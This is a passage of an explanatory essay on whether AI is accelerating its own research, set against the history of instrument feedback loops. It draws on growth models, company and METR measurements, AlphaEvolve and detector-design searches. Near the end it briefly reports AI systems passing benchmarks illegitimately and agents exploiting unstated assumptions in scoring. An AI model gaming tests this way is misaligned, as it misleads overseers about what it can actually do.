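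One can also estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from a steady record. λ is below 1 if doubling the number of people less than doubles the number of ideas, which can happen because some of them duplicate each other's work. Estimating the two exponents separately requires a period in which effort changed abruptly. Accelerators had one in the early 1990s, when governments gave up two large colliders. But accelerator budgets mostly pay for construction, so one would first have to isolate the money spent on finding better designs.

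The loop strength also depends on how progress is measured. The beam energy on a Livingston chart is proportional to the square of the usable energy, so a loop strength of 0.5 for usable energy becomes 0.75 for beam energy. The threshold is one on both measures, but if progress is measured by the logarithm of the energy, a loop strength of one becomes zero.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected this kind of data for several industries. They defined *research productivity* as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. It would stay constant if the loop strength and λ were both one, but they found it falling almost everywhere they looked. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but each doubling now takes more than 18 times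 as many researchers as it did then.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity for chips falls by 6.8 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, it has halved every 13 years since the 1930s. They also estimated how steeply research productivity falls as technology improves, and subtracting that figure from one gives the loop strength. The loop strength is 0.8 for chips, −2.4 for the whole economy, and −3.5 or −6.2 for corn yields, depending on the measure. The only result above one is 1.9 for cotton, and their other measure of cotton gives −1.5.

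Chips therefore have one of the strongest loops in the study, although they are its best-known example of falling research productivity. Companies increased their research on chips so quickly that productivity fell a long way even with mild diminishing returns. The 0.8 may still make the loop look stronger than it is, because knowledge from other fields, such as materials science, would raise research productivity. Bloom and colleagues correctly argue that, for the same reason, this knowledge can't explain the fall in productivity.

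Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho raise a more basic objection in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The precise figures are reliable only if you already accept Jones's equation, in which research effort is an important cause of growth. Data for the American economy don't show this by themselves, because growth stayed level or slowed while the number of researchers multiplied. That would also happen if their number hardly mattered.

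### From algorithms to capabilities and back

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) applied Jones's equation to AI research. In this version, A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold.

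Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They make the next ones easier or harder to find, which is Jones's φ. They also make AI systems more capable, and capable systems can help to find new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop. Its links multiply, as in the loop from microscopes to chips and back, and the strengths of the two paths add up:

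loop strength = φ + p · q

where p is the percentage rise in capability from one percent better algorithms, and q is the percentage rise in the rate of algorithmic improvement from one percent more capability. Suppose φ is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 0.6. The total is 0.7, and growth fades unless outside inputs keep rising. Doubling either link would bring it to exactly 1.

In this model, automating all of AI research would not guarantee an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

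Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower loop in which more capable systems earn money that buys more computers. They leave it out of their main calculation. AI companies still pay for research largely with investors' money, which depends on expectations more than on current sales.

### Bottlenecks as complementary inputs

Two inputs are *complementary* when more of one is worth little without more of the other. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half of the compute. Making one of them 1 percent more efficient then makes the whole about 0.5 percent more efficient. If AI can improve only that process and cuts its compute use to a tenth, the process accounts for only about an eleventh of the remaining total. Another 1 percent improvement then gains only about 0.09 percent overall, so the link has lost more than four-fifths of its strength. Cunningham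 and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the loop strength exceeds one for a while and then drops back.

Several inputs could limit the pace of AI research. AI systems may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case progress would be limited by the supply of human researchers. High-quality data may run short. Experiments need computing power, and by one estimate they took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Economists have tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, but the results are inconclusive.

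Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs. If all progress came from such algorithms, AI capability would stop improving soon after companies stopped buying computers. But researchers may have found so many of them because their computing power kept growing. If computing power were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work in small runs.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the limit as a matter of which improvements AI can find. They compare AI agents to robots that pick apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Let h be the share of possible improvements within reach. The share still unfound is then

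h · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find things. Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. If h is 0.4, agents alone will always leave 60 percent unfound. Each new generation of agents produces a jump, after which progress returns to the pace that humans set. For the loop to sustain itself, every doubling of the length of task that agents can handle must improve research enough to more than double it again in the next generation.

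Some evidence supports this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11 percent faster. Karpathy called the gains real but not groundbreaking. In a similar test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work kept producing gains. However, the curve for the agents comes from a single run.

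### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues multiplied three quantities to see whether AI research is accelerating by itself. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than one.

The return to research is the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which on a steady path equals the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Assuming that both triple every year, the ratio is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI systems. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, if better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computing power. For the feedback loop to accelerate, each additional point must then raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15 percent, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the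 AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

The estimated actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

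Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it is the staff's own impression. It also describes people's tasks, while research depends on computing power too. The figure is for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point.

But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the gain per point was probably rising. If the gain rose in a straight line from zero, its latest value would be twice the average, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too, because published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the effect of changing only that estimate.

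| Algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year by | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would be enough. But if research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, as it might be now that laboratories run so many AI agents, the threshold rises from 15 to about 23 percent.

The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for settling whether AI progress is accelerating by itself. In a note on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call it "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They are least certain about how capability affects algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. A randomised trial that gave some researchers a newer model and others an older one would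 measure that effect much better than a survey.

### Delay

Jones's equation has no time lag, so an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, someone has to build and test the next system first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds this delay. It defines a reproduction number R, like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. R is the boost that a capability gain gives to later research, counting only the part that survives testing and gets into the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra gain grows from one generation to the next if R is above one, which amounts to a loop strength above one, and dies away if R is below one.

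The length of the delay doesn't affect whether R is above one, but it limits how fast the extra gain can grow. However much research a laboratory does, the growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R at 1.5, the extra gain needs at least 1.7 delays to double, or about ten months if the delay is half a year. Vacuum gauges gave false readings for about thirty years before anyone redesigned them. With a delay that long, doubling would take at least 51 years, so the loop could be accelerating and still look slow for a whole career.

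Rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop is strong either, since a large budget can produce it even when R is below one. R can also fall as a method approaches its limits and further gains get harder, until a new method raises it again. Accelerators went through several such cycles, although Burtsev's model doesn't show that their R was ever above one.

A group of laboratories can also sustain growth that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's work. Their combined R is 1.1, so gains that would die out in either laboratory alone grow as they pass back and forth.

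Burtsev's simulations use a delay of half a year, which he considers plausible but did not estimate. He also chose the size of the boost and the rate at which progress gets harder, because existing evidence doesn't determine them. In his four scenarios, changing only the size of the boost changes the time until AI matches broad human competence from about 21 years to less than five.

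## How far the instrument record fits AI that speeds up AI research

The growth models depend heavily on how much each new AI system speeds up the research that produces the next one. Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on staff impressions for this figure, and Burtsev chose a value. The best evidence so far is an estimate METR published in November 2026, which draws on Anthropic's internal data. Most of the other figures come from the AI companies themselves.

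### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Most of the table comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The last row comes from a later Anthropic post, which *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered in September. Anthropic used Claude models as judges for the last three rows.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
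| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (the 2024 level) | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Claude's next step beats a researcher's poor choice | 51%, November 2025 model | 64%, April 2026 model |
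| AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The amount of code is the weakest of these measures, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The training-program test is better because every new model gets the same task. Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends on how wasteful the program was to begin with, so the 52-fold speedup on this test won't carry over to real training runs.

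The comparison of next steps is easy to misread because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. At face value, the two results imply that Claude would do better than researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments.

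Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

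OpenAI published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents (reproduced in Willison 2026). The median researcher spent almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000, as much as many salaries. The chart is good evidence that researchers use the agents heavily, but it measures spending rather than output, so it can't show that research got faster.

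### What outsiders have measured

People who use AI tools can misjudge how much the tools help them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives new data. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, though neither reduction was clearly different from zero. By then many developers refused to do any of their work without AI, or kept the tasks they most wanted it for out of the study. The follow-up therefore probably understates the gain,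 and METR changed its design.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it was of little use as evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR then spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the figure is 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

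METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasoning that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. METR argues that growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough could have started it but could not explain why it has lasted.

If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Staff had estimated their own gain at about fourfold in March, and in October some said in informal polls that they worked up to 12 times faster. A fourfold gain in people's work can fit a 1.7-fold gain in progress if that work determines only about half of the pace and computing determines the rest.

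The estimate has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

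Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, the company said it had not reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it already has. Cotra's post about METR's findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,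 within a year.

Progress compounds without extra outside inputs only if the loop strength is above one, and a doubled pace doesn't show that it is. Suppose the loop strength was 0.4 before AI began to help and 0.7 afterwards, as in the invented example for the core feedback loop. By the formula g = λ·g_L/(1 − φ), growth would settle at twice its old rate, because 1/0.3 is twice 1/0.6, and it would stay there. If the loop strength were above one, the pace would instead keep rising over the next year or two, even if computing power and staff kept growing at the same rate.

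### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The best-documented closed link in AI research is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next proposals.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers too large for a chip to handle whole, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. The company reported in May 2025 that this made the affected operation 23 percent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken up about 5 percent of training time. This kind of work had taken expert engineers weeks, but AlphaEvolve needed days of automated experiments.

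This passes the closed-link test, because an AI model found something that made the next model cheaper to train. But the gain was small. If algorithms get three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1 percent gain equals about three days of progress. A loop made up only of such gains would need more than a hundred a year to match the present pace.

### AI as a designer of instruments

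Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, describes AI as "our newest instrument" and compares it to a telescope. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, also calls it a tool for building better tools and describes a flywheel in which each turn strengthens the next. His example is GNoME, a program that learned from about 48,000 known stable materials and predicted 380,000 more, which laboratories still have to make and test. The example shows how AI can lead to findings, but Kohli doesn't describe any of these materials being used to build better AI.

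The sociologist James Evans titled his *Nature* review of Krauss's book "Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools". In the passage that Krauss quotes on his website, Evans writes that "to think differently, we must first build the tools to see differently". Evans also co-wrote the study finding that scientists who use AI cover a narrower range of topics. New instruments might be one way to counter that.

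The most developed example is the design of gravitational-wave detectors. Just ten optical elements, such as mirrors and beam splitters, can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts, and people have explored very few of them. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) replaced the choice between layouts with a single grid of mirrors and beam splitters, whose smaller version has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A mirror set to let all the light through acts as if it were absent, so changing the numbers can turn the grid into almost any layout, including LIGO's.

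Their program ran a thousand searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours. It found 50 designs that were more sensitive in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors. They had first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings, so any further gain had to come from a new layout. A detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for studying what is left after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, which could mean 69 times as many detections.

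Most of the designs the researchers examined use an unusual arrangement in which two lasers feed the arms from the side. One has two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager has a single 152-watt laser. The researchers worked out why the arrangement helps only after the program had found it. The same happened in laser cooling, where physicists produced colder atoms before they could explain why they were colder.

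Detector builders wrote the simulator, and the simulation used laser noise that LIGO measured during its third observing run. If someone built one of these designs and it worked, it would be a closed link even if only gravitational-wave detectors counted as the instrument. Squeezed light would not qualify under that definition. It would be a modest case of AI, though, because the program that produced the designs used standard numerical optimisation and no language model.

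A later version does use a neural network. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained one on a million random designs to imitate the slow simulator. They used it to propose new designs, checked these with the real simulator, and used the results as training data for the next round. This method reached a given sensitivity in about three and a half hours instead of 32 for a grid with 169 adjustable numbers, but saved only 15 minutes for the smallest grid. They used simplified detectors, so they had made the search faster but had not yet found a better detector.

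AI agents can also help build and run instruments. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), by a group at the University of Maryland, describes agents that set up an NMR spectrometer on live hardware, to a frequency precision of about 1 hertz, and turned a published idea for a microwave component into a design ready to manufacture. The group itself judged how useful the results were.

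This kind of help could matter most in the middle step of an instrument loop, where someone turns a finding into a design. Radio-tube engineers understood the effect of soft X-rays about a decade before gauge researchers did. An AI system that had read the literature of both fields might have made the connection, if the engineers had written down what they knew.

### The objection that AI does some of the thinking

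Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, accept that AI belongs in a line with the telescope and the microscope. They say it differs from earlier instruments, which extended the senses or sped up calculation, because AI systems are beginning to propose models, criticise them and revise assumptions. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, goes further and calls AI a participant in research. He writes that with the most autonomous systems, the scientist may do little more than set the goal and supervise.

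The line between sensing and reasoning was already blurred. In electron ptychography, for example, a computer works out an image that no person could work out by eye. Scientists also still use AI far more for analysis than for developing ideas. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that about a third of the 207,000 research sessions Anthropic studied from August and September were for analysing data, and another third were for writing. Only 4 percent were for developing ideas and hypotheses, which take up about 7 percent of researchers' time.

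Still, the objection is right that AI differs from instruments such as telescopes. AI systems do some of the work of choosing what to study next in their own field and writing the software for better systems, which a telescope can't do. The instrument record is therefore a guide to AI's loop only after allowing for differences in what each cycle feeds into the next, how long a cycle takes, what has to come from outside, where progress stops and who checks it.

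### Labour as well as knowledge

Builders of vacuum gauges and clocks got knowledge from their instruments but had to do the rest of the work themselves. AI systems sometimes supply knowledge, as AlphaEvolve did, but more often they supply labour. For example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the single debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

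It is doubtful whether this counts as a closed link. Claude learned a fact about one company's software that will not help anyone design a better model, but learning it got model training going again. The test works for instruments because they contribute knowledge, but it would miss much of what AI contributes.

AI's loop is stronger because AI contributes labour as well as findings. A finding helps only with the problem it is about. Fraunhofer's lines, for example, improved the measurement of glass but did not help with the weight of mirrors. Labour can go to whatever is holding up progress at the time, at least if the work happens on a computer. AI research is unusually well suited to this. In Anthropic's study, people in AI and machine learning were 1.2 percent of the world's researchers but accounted for 15 percent of the research sessions with Anthropic's coding tool.

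METR's estimate supports this too. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that most of the speed-up came from this help, although there were signs that more independent contributions might soon matter. It therefore seems fairly certain that the models speed up research, but much less certain by how much.

### Months instead of decades

In the case histories, a finding often took decades to lead to a better instrument. AI companies release new models every few months, and an improvement to training software can take effect as soon as engineers install it.

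In Burtsev's model, a shorter delay makes a loop faster but not stronger. AI's loop would therefore fade or accelerate within years instead of decades, so a strong loop would be much easier to notice.

The evidence for short delays is good where engineers improve software but weaker for basic ideas. Researchers knew how to train neural networks of several layers in the 1980s, but the method became dominant only after about 2012, when they had enough data and fast graphics chips. The turbomolecular pump had a similar delay for a similar reason, since the idea was ready before the hardware was.

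Shorter delays between rounds also leave less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one, as 80,000 Hours points out.

### Chips, power and money

Every instrument in the earlier case histories needed outside inputs, but AI needs them on a much larger scale. Anthropic says its trend could stall because chip factories, power grids or data connections can't expand fast enough, or because of a sudden loss of computing power or electricity. This dependence makes AI's loop weaker than it looks, since much of ordinary progress comes from bigger computers. METR's finding that computing power didn't cause the extra speed since October 2025 doesn't show that progress would continue without more of it.

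A feedback loop that runs through a supplier can count as part of the instrument's own loop if the instrument's users make up most of the supplier's market. AI now meets that condition, because most sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, are to data centres, largely for AI. Better AI therefore leads to more money for chips, something astronomers could never have achieved. But there is little sign that chip makers are held back mainly by a lack of better AI, and this loop can run only as fast as new factories are built, which takes years.

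### Limits and changes of principle

Instruments such as cyclotrons and light microscopes improved until they reached a limit set by a law of nature, and progress resumed when someone found a different principle. Nobody knows of a similar law for AI. Abbe could calculate the smallest spacing that a light microscope can resolve, but there is no formula for the least computing power that a given AI ability requires.

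*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence for a stronger loop, but it covers only about a year at one company. Microscope makers also saw no sign of a fundamental limit for more than two centuries, until Abbe worked it out.

Some evidence also suggests that AI progress comes in bursts, as accelerator progress did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. People came up with that method, so the burst came at least partly from a new principle rather than from AI's help.

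In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI was causing an acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute could have explained it. METR has since published data from several newer models, which removes much of this objection. But if a new principle caused part of the rise, that part will fade as the gains from the principle run out. On the whole, this comparison doesn't yet favour either side.

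### Nature or a benchmark

Physicists can directly check whether a microscope separates two atoms, or compare two clocks. But much of the evidence on AI comes from human-written tests, which a system can pass without the ability they are meant to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

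The same thing happens with simulators. Krenn and colleagues had to calculate a detector's sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because the program often produced useless designs with fewer. Kohli reports a similar problem with AI agents, which tend to find solutions that break an assumption the scientists had not written down.

Automatic tests also make the loop fast. AlphaEvolve can try so many programs because a computer scores each one in moments. Its scores are as good as a physicist's measurements here, since engineers can time the training run. It is harder to score qualities that nobody can time, such as whether a research direction is worthwhile. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude had done well, and models from the same family may share mistakes, just as two thermometers of the same type can. Jimenez and colleagues add that false results from AI can enter the scientific literature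 and become training data for later systems.

Checking therefore weakens AI's loop, and could also make the loop look stronger than it is. People still have to do much of the checking, and Anthropic says that code review has become a bottleneck. An automatic reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website.

Clean metal surfaces gave vacuum researchers an independent check on the triode gauge. For AI, the closest equivalent is a record of results outside the companies' own tests. In August, METR (2026) published a note in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have sped up discovery. Such records are incomplete and also depend on people's effort, but they don't rely on tests written by AI companies.
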